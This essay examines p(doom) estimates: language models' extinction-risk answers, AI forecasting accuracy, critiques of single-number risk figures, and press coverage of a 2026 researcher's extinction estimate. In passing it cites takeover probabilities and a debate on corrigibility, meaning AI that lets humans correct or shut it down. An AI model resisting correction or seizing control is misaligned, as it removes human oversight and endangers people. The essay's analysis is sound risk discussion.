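For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The question used the exact wording of a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models gave similar answers, with a median of 10% and 90% of them between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 70%.

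Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, which developers then shape further in training. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Newer models agreed with each other even more closely than older ones. If Kauk is right, asking 241 models tells us little more than asking a few, and agreement between four is weak evidence that they are right.

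More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The estimate was 7% for a typical model costing $0.03 per million words or word fragments of input, and 13.2% for one costing $16. The higher estimates may reflect a better understanding of the danger or just different opinions picked up in training, and Kauk's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

AIRO's models do research and give different answers for different dates, so they aren't simply repeating a familiar number. But web searches create a new way for them to share errors. A model that looks up forecasts of AI catastrophe will quite likely find LEAP's, and might adjust its answer towards them. Its answer would then partly repeat the experts' opinion, and people might cite the two as separate evidence.

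### How good are AI forecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute takes the models seriously mainly because of their record on ordinary questions. It runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems and people forecast outcomes such as economic statistics and the answers to prediction-market questions. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events.

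Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, had already objected to this kind of comparison in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Its main complaint is that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. A statistical adjustment is supposed to make up for the difference in difficulty. Also, so many systems enter that one may beat the human score by luck. The company pointed out that superforecasters were still well ahead on market questions, but that was no longer true by July. The objection about the old scores still holds, and the Institute, which acknowledges it, planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

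Other evidence suggests that AI forecasters are good. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus tournament open to people. A year earlier he had thought such systems couldn't compete with the best humans. (He now works with a company that makes an AI forecaster.) He attributes their success to how much research they can do. One agent, for example, read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. He adds that they still sometimes apply probability wrongly or trust their own reasoning too much.

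But most of these successes belong to specialised systems. Alexander estimates that general models like ChatGPT and Claude, the kind AIRO uses, are about six months behind. Neither specialised nor general systems have a record on global catastrophes. If the world gets safely through 2030, that will favour the experts' 0.3% over the models' 0.47% by a factor of only 1.002, which is almost no evidence about which forecast was better. The Institute calls automated forecasting a supplement to asking people, which seems about right.

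### Forecasts that depend on a benchmark score

De Neufville argues that the main problem with a single probability is its limited use to decision-makers, more than its accuracy. They also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. AIRO tries to provide some of this information by asking how the risk depends on AI progress over the next six months.

Each model first forecasts the highest score that any AI system will have on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months. In September, the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then estimates the risks again, assuming a particular score. When the models assumed a high score, one they gave a 25% chance of being exceeded, their estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would take the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

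The six-month deadline is an improvement on scenarios for 2030. In March the Institute can check whether the score was high and whether the models' estimates then rise by about 40%, as they predicted. Asking the same four models, if they are still available, would be best, because otherwise a change in the estimates could come from using different models.

The 1.42 is open to doubt, though. Alexander reports that about a year before his November 2026 essay, the Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The Institute is working on a new test, with results due in a few months. AIRO's launch paper also has preliminary forecasts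 for different policies. These need even more caution, since a government might adopt a policy because AI already looks dangerous.

We can at least test whether a model's answers are consistent without waiting for any event. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) checked whether seven AI models obey the law of total probability. In one kind of problem, a model received the past records of some news sources and their reports on a new claim. In separate conversations, it estimated the chance that the claim was true, the chance that a particular source was careful, the chance that the claim was true if that source was careful, and the chance that it was true if the source was careless. The first estimate should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the model's estimated chances that the source was careful or careless.

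The average mismatch was less than 2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which are relatives of the models on the dashboard. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model, did worst. Its typical mismatch was big enough to multiply a small probability by about 1.45, roughly the effect that AIRO reports for a high score. Every model was less accurate on the problems where its answers didn't fit together, so mismatches were also a useful warning sign.

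These results are encouraging for the best models, but Potash only used problems whose true answers were between 10% and 90%, so they don't show that the models are equally consistent at 0.47%. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used a harsher test, calculating how much a gambler could be certain of winning by betting against a model's inconsistent forecasts about share prices. They found substantial inconsistency, which grew when the events had more logical connections. Irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold. AIRO's questions are closely connected, since a catastrophe by 2030 is also one by 2050, and one that AI causes is also one from any cause. Its published medians are consistent with both of these relationships.

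### Almost everyone was too slow

Everything in the LEAP table depends on how fast AI improves, and forecasters have a bad record of predicting that. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted for the next six months took six to 18 months.

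Todd is a LEAP panellist himself, and included his own mistakes:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
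| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

His first two forecasts were more ambitious than most of the panel's. AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, a $1 million award for each of seven famous problems. The LEAP experts came closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

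Forecasters also underestimated AI forecasters. Early in 2026, the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, and the median expert expected 2030. AI systems had probably matched that score by July. Readers can't rely on the dashboard's models to correct for this, since Alexander says AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too. In early summer, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026. Some experts told him that these underestimates don't necessarily mean anything is wrong with the forecasters' methods.

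Forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress on some questions, but most expected AI to have had little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. This is somewhat reassuring about the risk forecasts, which also concern AI's effects on the world, not just its test results.

The conditional figures are useful here because they let readers correct for the panel's slowness. Suppose someone accepts the experts' conditional estimates, ignores the moderate scenario, and thinks rapid progress is 75% likely. Their risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 would be:

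0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 5% = 4%

That is twice the panel's overall figure. Todd's results alone may not justify 75%, since the rapid scenario needs AI that matches the best humans at physical work by 2030, and most of his surprises were in maths, programming and revenue. But even a reader certain of the rapid scenario would only reach 5% by 2050. Christiano estimates about a 50% chance of a takeover within three years if development continues at full speed. Part of the gap between 5% and 50% is the difference between a takeover and mass death, and most of the rest must come from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do.

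## Refusals to give a number, and the case for still asking

When the hosts of the podcast *Hard Fork* asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for his p(doom) in early 2024, he said it was "nonsense to put a probability on it", according to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*. He reasoned that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about the danger, so nobody knows how large it is. But he said the risk was above zero, and that people should research it carefully instead of waiting until AGI is about to arrive.

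Disagreement between experts is a good reason to give a wide range, but it doesn't mean there is nothing to estimate. "Above zero" is also too weak to support what Hassabis recommends. The chance of an asteroid destroying London tonight is above zero, and nobody needs to debate it. If he thinks the risk from AI deserves serious research, he must think it is much higher than that.

Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher at the same company, seems to have a number but keeps it to himself. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, quotes his reply to an interviewer. Nanda said he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and that interviewers who routinely ask for quick guesses make them seem more important than they are. His silence makes it a little harder to settle one of the best crux questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, which was whether three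 of five named researchers, including Nanda, would halve their risk estimates.

Other people will give a number, but only after the asker specifies what would have to happen, by when and on what condition. These refusals call for different replies. A better question may be enough for someone who objects to the wording, but it won't help someone who thinks there is no number to give.

### "Numbers should come from numbers"

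Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained about p(doom), which surprised the LessWrong poster, who had assumed, as many people do, that he invented it or at least approved of it. Yudkowsky wrote on X that he had spent two decades yelling at people to stop trading made-up "AI timelines" (guesses about when AGI will arrive) at parties. Just as they seemed to be listening, he wrote, they started trading p(doom) instead.

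He wants any such figure to depend on what people do about the danger. He also points out that people who give the same number may have wildly different ideas of how AI works. For example, in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, an episode of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Shapira asked two alignment researchers for their p(doom). Assuming that developers rush ahead, Max Harms of MIRI gave 80–95% and Jeremy Gillen, formerly of MIRI, gave 90–99%. Despite their similar estimates, they spent much of the episode disagreeing about Harms's research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that keeps humans in charge and lets them correct it or shut it down. Harms thought that aiming for corrigibility would leave ten problems to solve instead of eleven. Gillen agreed that it was a good target, but didn't think anyone could reach it by finding failures and patching them, as Harms proposed.

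Yudkowsky also objects that most people giving the numbers have had no training in expressing beliefs as probabilities. He says his own intuitions are only rough log-odds, and he thinks that forcing his mind to express them as probabilities might damage them. (Log-odds measure belief in multiples, so moving from odds of 1:1 to 10:1 is as big a step as moving from 10:1 to 100:1.) He also says the number works socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign".

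He has held this position since at least 2008. In an essay that year on when to use probabilities, he advised that in most cases people should not use non-numerical methods to create what look like numerical probabilities. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. A p(doom) usually doesn't meet this standard, unlike a weather service's 20% forecast, which comes from measurements and past records.

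This seems too strict as a general rule. Superforecasters often start from judgement, and their scores show that the resulting numbers can be good. But they can be scored only because their questions resolve, so the rule is more reasonable for extinction, where nobody can learn from their mistakes. One commenter under the post still wanted a fuller defence of the rule, since numbers are clearer than words and let people check whether their beliefs are consistent.

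Some people think Yudkowsky is partly responsible for p(doom). The forum user Orthonormal traced it to "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky's 2022 April Fools' Day post, which discussed humanity's remote chances of success in log-odds. Yudkowsky replied that the post was about fighting for *changes* in the log-odds and never tried to give an absolute number. The dates also don't fit Orthonormal's theory very well, because Rohin Shah had used the term in conversation with Yudkowsky nearly five months before the post.

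People can often decide what to do by estimating how much an action would change the risk, without knowing the level of risk. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves eight million lives in expectation whether the risk starts at 2% or 60%. Gowers was less worried than Jacob Tsimerman, the founder of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, but he agreed to advise it because the stakes were high and he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

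### What policy would be enough?

Yudkowsky suggests asking people a different question, namely which "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they believe would prevent extinction. Their answer would be the least drastic policy that they think would work.

One commenter's answer to this question showed how much their view depended on the cost of training, which a bare percentage would not have revealed. The commenter expected AGI to lead quickly to a superintelligence that nobody could control. If building AGI required models many times larger than today's, they thought the minimum policy was a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a military treaty between China and the United States. But if somebody could adapt an existing model into AGI for less than $50 million, they thought perhaps no policy would be enough.

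Talking about policies can also end an argument. Another commenter had been arguing with someone about the value of free speech without making progress. Once the commenter described specific mechanisms for social media, the two quickly agreed on what to do.

The forum user 1a3orn disliked p(doom) but thought the replacement, which asks what policy is necessary, had just as many problems. 1a3orn objected that the question doesn't specify whose policy to consider, which could be a UN treaty, a rule made by American regulators, or a plan somehow put into the minds of the people running the top AI companies. It also asks for a single policy, when several weak ones might work together. And if any one of 13 policies would be enough, none of them is necessary, so 1a3orn thought it would make more sense to ask for the smallest sufficient policy.

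The word "prevent" causes more trouble, because it is unclear whether a treaty that lowered someone's estimate of extinction from 60% to 8% would count as preventing it. One commenter couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky wanted a policy that left a 50%, 10%, 1% or 0% chance of extinction. The poster guessed that a sensible target was to make the risk from AI no higher than the background risk of nuclear war, which is also a probability. Anyone who answers the policy question therefore needs at least a rough idea of the number it was meant to replace.

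A defender of the question found this needlessly intellectual, arguing that if someone asks how to fix a door, "replace the broken hinge" is a good answer, and nobody demands the probability that the new hinge will work. The reply was that fixing doors is vastly easier than predicting the future. In 1920, it would have been more sensible to ask which policies best supported peace, and how, than to ask for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next 50 years.

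At least one commenter on the post firmly defended bottom-line estimates. This person thought it would be "crazy" never to give one for AI takeover when discussing its risk, and didn't understand Yudkowsky's objection. Anyone choosing between two safety plans has to judge which one makes takeover less likely, though they may not need precise figures. Yudkowsky asked for this kind of estimate when he requested a figure that depends on people's actions, so he and the commenter may disagree less than they seem to. Another commenter who wanted rough takeover estimates complained mainly about the word "doom", because it could mean several events with quite different probabilities.

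The policy question is probably best as a follow-up. People who have thought about AI for years give better answers to it than to p(doom), but someone who has never considered the subject can say "maybe 5%" much more easily than they can design a treaty.

### Isaac King's advice to drop the term

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, published on 2 January 2024, King wanted people to drop the term altogether, partly because it was ambiguous and partly because he thought it was terrible for persuading people. In his many arguments about AI on Twitter, he found that people who wanted faster AI development would dismiss the figure as made up. When he or others tried to explain probability to them, they often ended up rejecting probability theory entirely.

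King noted that people had convinced the world that climate change, nuclear war and asteroids were dangerous without centring the discussion on specific numbers. They made plenty of estimates but kept them to academic settings. He thought it was a bad idea to combine an unfamiliar way of talking with an unfamiliar danger, and suggested first getting people used to percentages on harmless subjects, with statements like "60% I'll go to the party tonight". With a general audience, he would just call AI risky.

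He labelled all this speculation, and one reader offered a counterargument. The reader pointed out that many people had dismissed concern for the far future as mathematical blackmail, since a large enough number of future lives can justify spending any amount on a tiny risk. The reader thought the biggest change came when advocates emphasised that the chance of catastrophe wasn't tiny. The reply was that advocates can say "bad things are likely" without saying "bad things are 50% likely".

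That is true, but "likely" can hide a large disagreement, so the LessWrong poster preferred a rough range. King's other suggestion seems better. When he talks to people who understand probability, he describes exactly which events he means.

He also worried that p(doom) had become a sign of group membership. Some people used a high number to show that they were among those worried about AI, and their opponents used "doomer" to dismiss the whole group. 1a3orn had similarly noticed people with high estimates saying that those with low ones should be ignored, and vice versa.

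Defenders of the term p(doom) respond to the charge of ambiguity by saying that people can define it. In ordinary conversation, someone can say "the chance that all of us die within a generation of superintelligence" and then give a figure. Defenders also ask why anyone singles out p(doom) when "I'm worried about AI" is no more precise.

Two people who exchange percentages may not notice that they mean different things, whereas "I'm worried" is obviously vague. For example, someone might expect AI to kill 99.999% of humanity and keep the rest alive for study. That would leave about 80,000 people, far above the Forecasting Research Institute's extinction threshold of 5,000, so this person could truthfully say that their probability of extinction was close to zero.

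*Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (2025) gives a less gruesome example. Suppose AI systems let humanity keep the Solar System but take everything else in the roughly 4 billion galaxies humans might have reached. Many people wouldn't call that doom, but it counts as an existential catastrophe by Nick Bostrom's definition. Someone could therefore have a p(doom) of 20% and put the chance of existential catastrophe at 90–98%.

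So defining the term works in conversation but less well in print. Christiano found that reporters repeated his percentage but lost track of which outcome it referred to.

### Averaging guesses that aren't independent

Harms told Shapira that he "kind of" hated p(doom) as a meme, partly because a listener might want any of three numbers. They would need his inside view to average several people's opinions, and his all-things-considered view to predict his behavior. If they wanted to learn something about AI from him, they would need to know how much the evidence had changed his estimate.

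A jar of beans illustrates the trouble with averaging. The average of many people's guesses is often close to the true number of beans, but only if they guess separately. Suppose one person writes down 1,000. The next person, an expert at estimating beans, is about to write 5,000 but sees the 1,000 and modestly writes 3,000 instead. That may well be a wise revision, but the average of the written guesses is now 2,000 instead of the 3,000 that independent guesses would have given, because the first person's opinion now has three quarters of the weight.

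Robins's 17.42% would cause the same problem, because 60% of its weight already comes from the superforecasters. Averaging it with the superforecasters' own figure gives them 80% of the weight and produces 9%. If their figure is instead averaged with the 42.22% that Robins reached by himself, the result is about 22%.

This is a real error, but people can avoid it without giving up on numbers. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast alone before they saw anyone else's answers. Interviewers could also ask for both an inside view and an all-things-considered view, since Hinton was willing to give both of his. An all-things-considered view can draw on historical comparisons as well as other people's opinions, such as what happened to the Neanderthals when modern humans arrived, so an average that used only inside views would lose some evidence.

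### Good news from a pessimist

Harms's last number, the one for learning from somebody, is a *likelihood ratio*. It compares how probable a piece of evidence would be under one hypothesis with how probable it would be under the other.

Imagine a gloomy man whose odds that humanity will die out in his lifetime are 99 to 1, or 99%. He bases this mostly on temperament. Then he learns of a promising alignment technique, and his odds of extinction fall to 9 to 1. If we ask for his p(doom), he says 90%, which still sounds hopeless. But his odds have changed a lot:

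new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

9 = 99 × 1/11

He judges the evidence to be eleven times as probable if humanity survives as if it dies out. Suppose a listener starts at 50% and trusts his judgement of the evidence but not his initial pessimism. Her odds of extinction fall from 1:1 to 1:11, a probability of about 8%. If she had instead averaged his 90% with her 50%, she would have risen to 70%, even though the evidence had lowered his own estimate.

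Harms is right that the change is more informative here, but it is also harder to ask for. People rarely remember what they believed before they saw the evidence, and much of what moved them may be impossible to separate from their temperament. An easier method is to ask for their estimate twice. Robins went from 3% to 8% while debating Shapira, a change the Shapira show notes describe as "actually huge". The five-point rise multiplied his odds by 2.8, and listeners had just heard the arguments that moved him.

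### Forecasting something people control

Harms also objected to using a probability "to characterize a situation where we have power". A forecast can change the outcome. If a man tells his wife that there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years, she may take it as a sign that he isn't committed and raise her own estimate to 14%, which worries him. A president who predicts that rival countries will never slow down AI development gives those countries a reason not to slow down.

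A reader of King's post similarly complained that p(doom), stated without any conditions, sounds like a constant of nature, even though regulation might change it dramatically.

A sensible reply is that hardly anyone has the power to change p(doom) much. One forecaster thought that making their best choices rather than their worst would probably change it by less than 0.01 percentage points. Such a person can forecast AI catastrophe much as they forecast the weather, as something they barely influence. The reply doesn't apply to the head of a leading AI company, though, and it applies less well to large groups, whose members can achieve more by acting together.

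People can expect to fail without giving up. The captain of a school football team about to play professionals should probably expect to lose, and should still spend the week looking for an unusual way to win. Calling the captain defeatist for making an accurate forecast would be a mistake. But if many listeners hear a high p(doom) as advice to despair, anyone speaking in public has to allow for that.

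An estimate of doom is much less misleading when paired with a second estimate that adds a condition. The physicist Michael Nielsen called the idea of a probability of doom "badly misleading". A commenter on *Michael Nielsen's notes on existential risk* gave two estimates and asked what was misleading about them. The commenter put the chance of any human being alive in 100 years at 7%, rising to 98% if MIRI were magically given control of all AI research or if all such research magically stopped. Someone who heard only the first figure might reasonably despair, but someone who heard both could conclude that nearly all of the danger depends on what people do.

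Conditions can also resolve apparent disagreements. Harms gave Shapira 80–95% on the condition of "charging forth", and said the condition was quite important. Shapira gave 50%, and explained that he had already averaged over futures in which developers pause and futures in which they don't. If we assume there is no risk when they pause, Shapira's 50% follows from Harms's range as long as the chance of charging ahead is between 53% and 63%:

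0.50 / 0.95 = 53%

0.50 / 0.80 = 63%

So they may not have disagreed about the technology. Harms still advised against collapsing everything into one number, which Shapira had cheerfully admitted to doing.

The condition needs careful wording. The LessWrong poster suggested separating overall p(doom) from the probability of doom "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques". A commenter objected that developers won't build superintelligence with present techniques. The conditional figure could therefore be much higher than what the person giving it really expects, and others would soon quote it as a forecast.

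Headlines can omit even a well-worded condition. At a summit on 23 October 2026, the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, and added, "It depends on what we do next." The headline of EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) gave the one in three without that condition, though the line underneath reported his call for companies to slow their largest training runs.

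### About one bit of information

Shapira regularly asks guests on his podcast "What's your P(Doom)?", but he accepts much of the criticism. If everybody's answer were between 10% and 90%, he would agree that arguing over whether 30% or 70% was better was a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range, and either dispute the use of probability or give a figure such as 0.1%.

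He estimates that the question yields about one *bit* of information, which is what we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. His own figures support this. If a third of guests fall outside the range and two thirds inside it, learning which group a guest belongs to is worth:

⅓ × log₂(3) + ⅔ × log₂(1.5) = 0.92 bits

Even one bit of information can be useful at the start of a conversation. Shapira's favourite example is a debate about AI policy between Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the policy analyst Dean Ball. Their argument became much clearer to him when Tegmark gave a p(doom) above 90% and Ball gave one below 0.1%, at least a 900-fold difference. Shapira thinks this difference explains most of their disagreement about policy.

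Differences in these estimates may well explain much of the disagreement over AI policy, since a restriction that looks essential at 90% can look absurd at 0.1%. But policy views can also influence the estimates, because people have a motive to find the risk small if they dislike regulation or large if they want a ban. A low estimate also doesn't always lead to a relaxed policy. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration considered even their own estimates alarming.

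*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends using the question in much the same way, to decide what to talk about next. If somebody who works on AI capabilities at a leading company gives less than 1%, the author explains the basic arguments. If they say 80%, the author skips those and discusses what a person in their position should do. The author doesn't find the number very useful between two people who already know the field well.

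The post's author is too quick to dismiss low answers, saying that a person below 1% is probably unfamiliar with the arguments, or "maybe dumb in some ways". The 2023 collaboration is strong evidence against treating that as a general rule, since its median sceptic was still far below 1% after weeks of studying the other side's arguments. Shapira takes a similar risk when he compares his question to checking whether someone thinks the Earth is round. Both are right that the number reveals a large disagreement, but it doesn't show who is mistaken.

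The comments under the same post include a good example of a number starting a useful conversation. The author's p(doom) was about 80%, and most of the remaining 20% came from the possibility that the US government would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people knew how to do it safely. A reader noticed that this left very little room for AI research to stall on a major obstacle, which the reader thought at least 10–20% likely. If the author had said only "very worried", the reader would have had no reason to raise this. They went on to discuss whether AGI might use too much energy to be worthwhile and whether AI could learn from as few examples as people do.

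Asking for a percentage can also bring out views that people are too polite to raise themselves. Many people who work on AI safety are cheerful and rarely mention that they think humanity will probably die. Asked how high the risk is, they say "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change. They usually make their view clear when asked for a p(doom), even if they complain about the question first.

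The writer Zvi Mowshowitz defends the term p(doom) because it is catchy and gets people thinking about existential risk who would otherwise ignore it. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and p(doom) isn't the only catchy way to raise the subject. METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete has also spread widely, and it at least shows data. But the more careful alternatives have trouble spreading. In 2021 Rob Bensinger sent a two-question survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. One question asked how likely it was that the future would lose much of its value because humanity did too little technical safety research. The other asked how likely this was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The LessWrong poster thought Bensinger's later chart, which covered many more aspects of people's views, was too complex for showing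 what people believe, except in an occasional survey that takes a lot of effort.

The critics and defenders of p(doom) disagree less than their titles suggest. *In partial defence of p(doom)* doesn't recommend spreading the term. Its author would welcome a better one, and defends asking people who don't know the term how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction. The listing for one Doom Debates episode includes a segment on whether Shapira should reframe his question. When Harms first declined to answer, Shapira asked him to suppose that there was no regulation and that companies went as fast as they liked. About two minutes later, Harms had given a range, a condition and an explanation of what was wrong with the original question.

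### Who is missing from the lists

If many people refuse to answer, the published numbers stop representing what experts think. A reader of *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask* objected that the range in the title left out people who give lower figures and people who refuse to give any. Another reader suspected a huge selection bias, since people who appear on AI safety podcasts or use the term "P(doom)" at all tend to have higher estimates.

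Refusals could skew the reported average a lot. Suppose a journalist asks ten researchers for their p(doom). Four answer, with 20%, 30%, 50% and 90%, so the journalist reports an average of 47.5%. The average for all ten would be about 20% if the six who declined privately think 2%, or 76% if they think 95%. The journalist can't tell which is closer to the group's real average.

An anonymous survey would get answers from some of the people who refused to give a number. Nanda could answer without encouraging anyone to quote him, and Harms might answer if the question specified whether developers press ahead. Neither change would satisfy Hassabis if he still thinks any probability is nonsense, so a careful survey should also report how many people left the question blank.

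## September 2026: what the public debate did with a new number

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned, and accused OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had spent three years as a researcher, of "gambling with our lives". He gave no percentage. That evening his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and volunteered his own estimate of ">10% within the next decade". Maxwell (2026) printed both posts in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

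Hubinger was more specific than most people who give a p(doom), because he named an outcome, the death of every human, and a deadline of about September 2036. But he stated no condition, so readers couldn't tell whether he assumed that companies would keep racing or that governments would step in. His figure of ">10%" covers both 11% and 90%. He also didn't break the estimate into components, and the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) noted that he hadn't explained how AI would kill everyone. Taken literally, his words might even mean a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone, though nearly everybody took him to mean that it *will*.

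He considered the risk from today's models low but was worried about AI building smarter versions of itself. The radio station Gaydio quotes him as saying this "is happening faster than we thought".

Fortune (2026) counted the episode as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023. This time, however, a senior researcher still at the company publicly agreed with the one who left. OpenAI had also disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July, and Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. According to Axios, Coxon's post drew over 110 million views.

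The share sale made some people suspicious of the warning. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, as suggesting that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". But Hubinger had also written that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which was unlikely to attract investors. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the warning could complicate the sale. He probably meant what he wrote, but that doesn't show that his estimate was accurate.

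Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, the public estimates from AI companies are too low. Readers of p(doom) lists had suspected they were too high.

### "This decade" and "the next decade"

Most reporters got the outcome right but were less careful with the deadline, the probability and the conditions. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave the deadline in its first sentence but not in its headline. Maxwell's headline rounded "more than 10%" down to 10%, and the line below it added "without proper safeguards", a condition that wasn't in Hubinger's post.

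Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". This was closer to Coxon's claim that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" than to Hubinger's estimate, which had a deadline several years later. Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly but then described his figure as the chance of destruction by 2030.

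The difference matters. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean this much by the end of 2030, 4.3 years after the post:

1 − 0.9^0.43 = 4.4%

The figure would be even lower if most of the danger came later, as one would expect from someone who considers today's models safe enough. So unless Hubinger's "more than 10%" meant much more than 10%, Shendruk's readers saw a forecast at least twice as alarming as the one he made.

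News outlets also attributed Hubinger's number to others. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), credited it to Coxon. The Information wrote that Hubinger's "company believes" AI could kill all humans within a decade. Hubinger had contributed to the second attribution by writing "we" in one sentence and "I personally" in the next.

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) complained that journalists "parrot the round numbers" and seldom ask for evidence. But he too got the claim slightly wrong, changing "more than 10%" to 10% and "could" to "will".

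Still, people who read these reports usually learned which outcome Hubinger meant and roughly by when. The 2023 headlines about Christiano's "50% chance of doom" gave neither. The most likely reason is that Hubinger put the outcome, the deadline and the number into two short sentences, so anyone who quoted him repeated all three. Christiano's careful definitions were in a separate post, which reporters could easily miss.

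### Hinton calls 10% "not unreasonable"

The next day Geoffrey Hinton appeared on the BBC programme *Newsnight*. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him saying that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Harford included the rest of the remark, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Hinton also told the programme that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to 凤凰网. This is hard to square with his claim that nobody knows how to estimate it, unless he has some reason to think it is above 1%. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills a tenth of humanity. Hubinger's event, everyone dying by 2036, would be one such catastrophe, so if the experts are consistent, their median for it is at most 2%, which is close to the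 figure Hinton called silly.

He has attached similar warnings to his numbers before. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him telling CNN in August that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In a discussion summarised in dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years and called such figures "gut feelings". His guesses are fairly consistent, however. At a constant yearly risk, 20% over 20 years is 10.6% over ten, although catastrophic harm is a broader outcome than extinction.

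Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that Hinton's number was based on neither science nor research, and that a scientist saying it didn't make it scientific. Hinton replied in a *Guardian* interview, which 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reported in October. He said he gave a number to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, not to make a prediction. Nobody, he said, would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

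Most people probably do use p(doom) this way in public. But the comparison only works if the number is roughly right. People do get into cars with a one-in-a-million chance of rolling over, so Hinton still needs a reason to think that AI is more like the car in the comparison than like one of those.

### Expertise, evidence and alarm

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that a percentage misleads the public about the person who gives it, because most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic assume it is an expert estimate. Epidemiologists in the COVID debates had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to work from, whereas nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold accepted that AI poses serious risks and that researchers should explain them publicly, but thought they could do so without a number.

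Gold also pointed out that Hubinger graduated in 2019 and that Coxon had only a few years of experience. This objection is weaker, because Hinton has worked on neural networks for decades and gives about the same figure, and by Gold's own argument no amount of experience would give anyone a track record of predicting extinctions.

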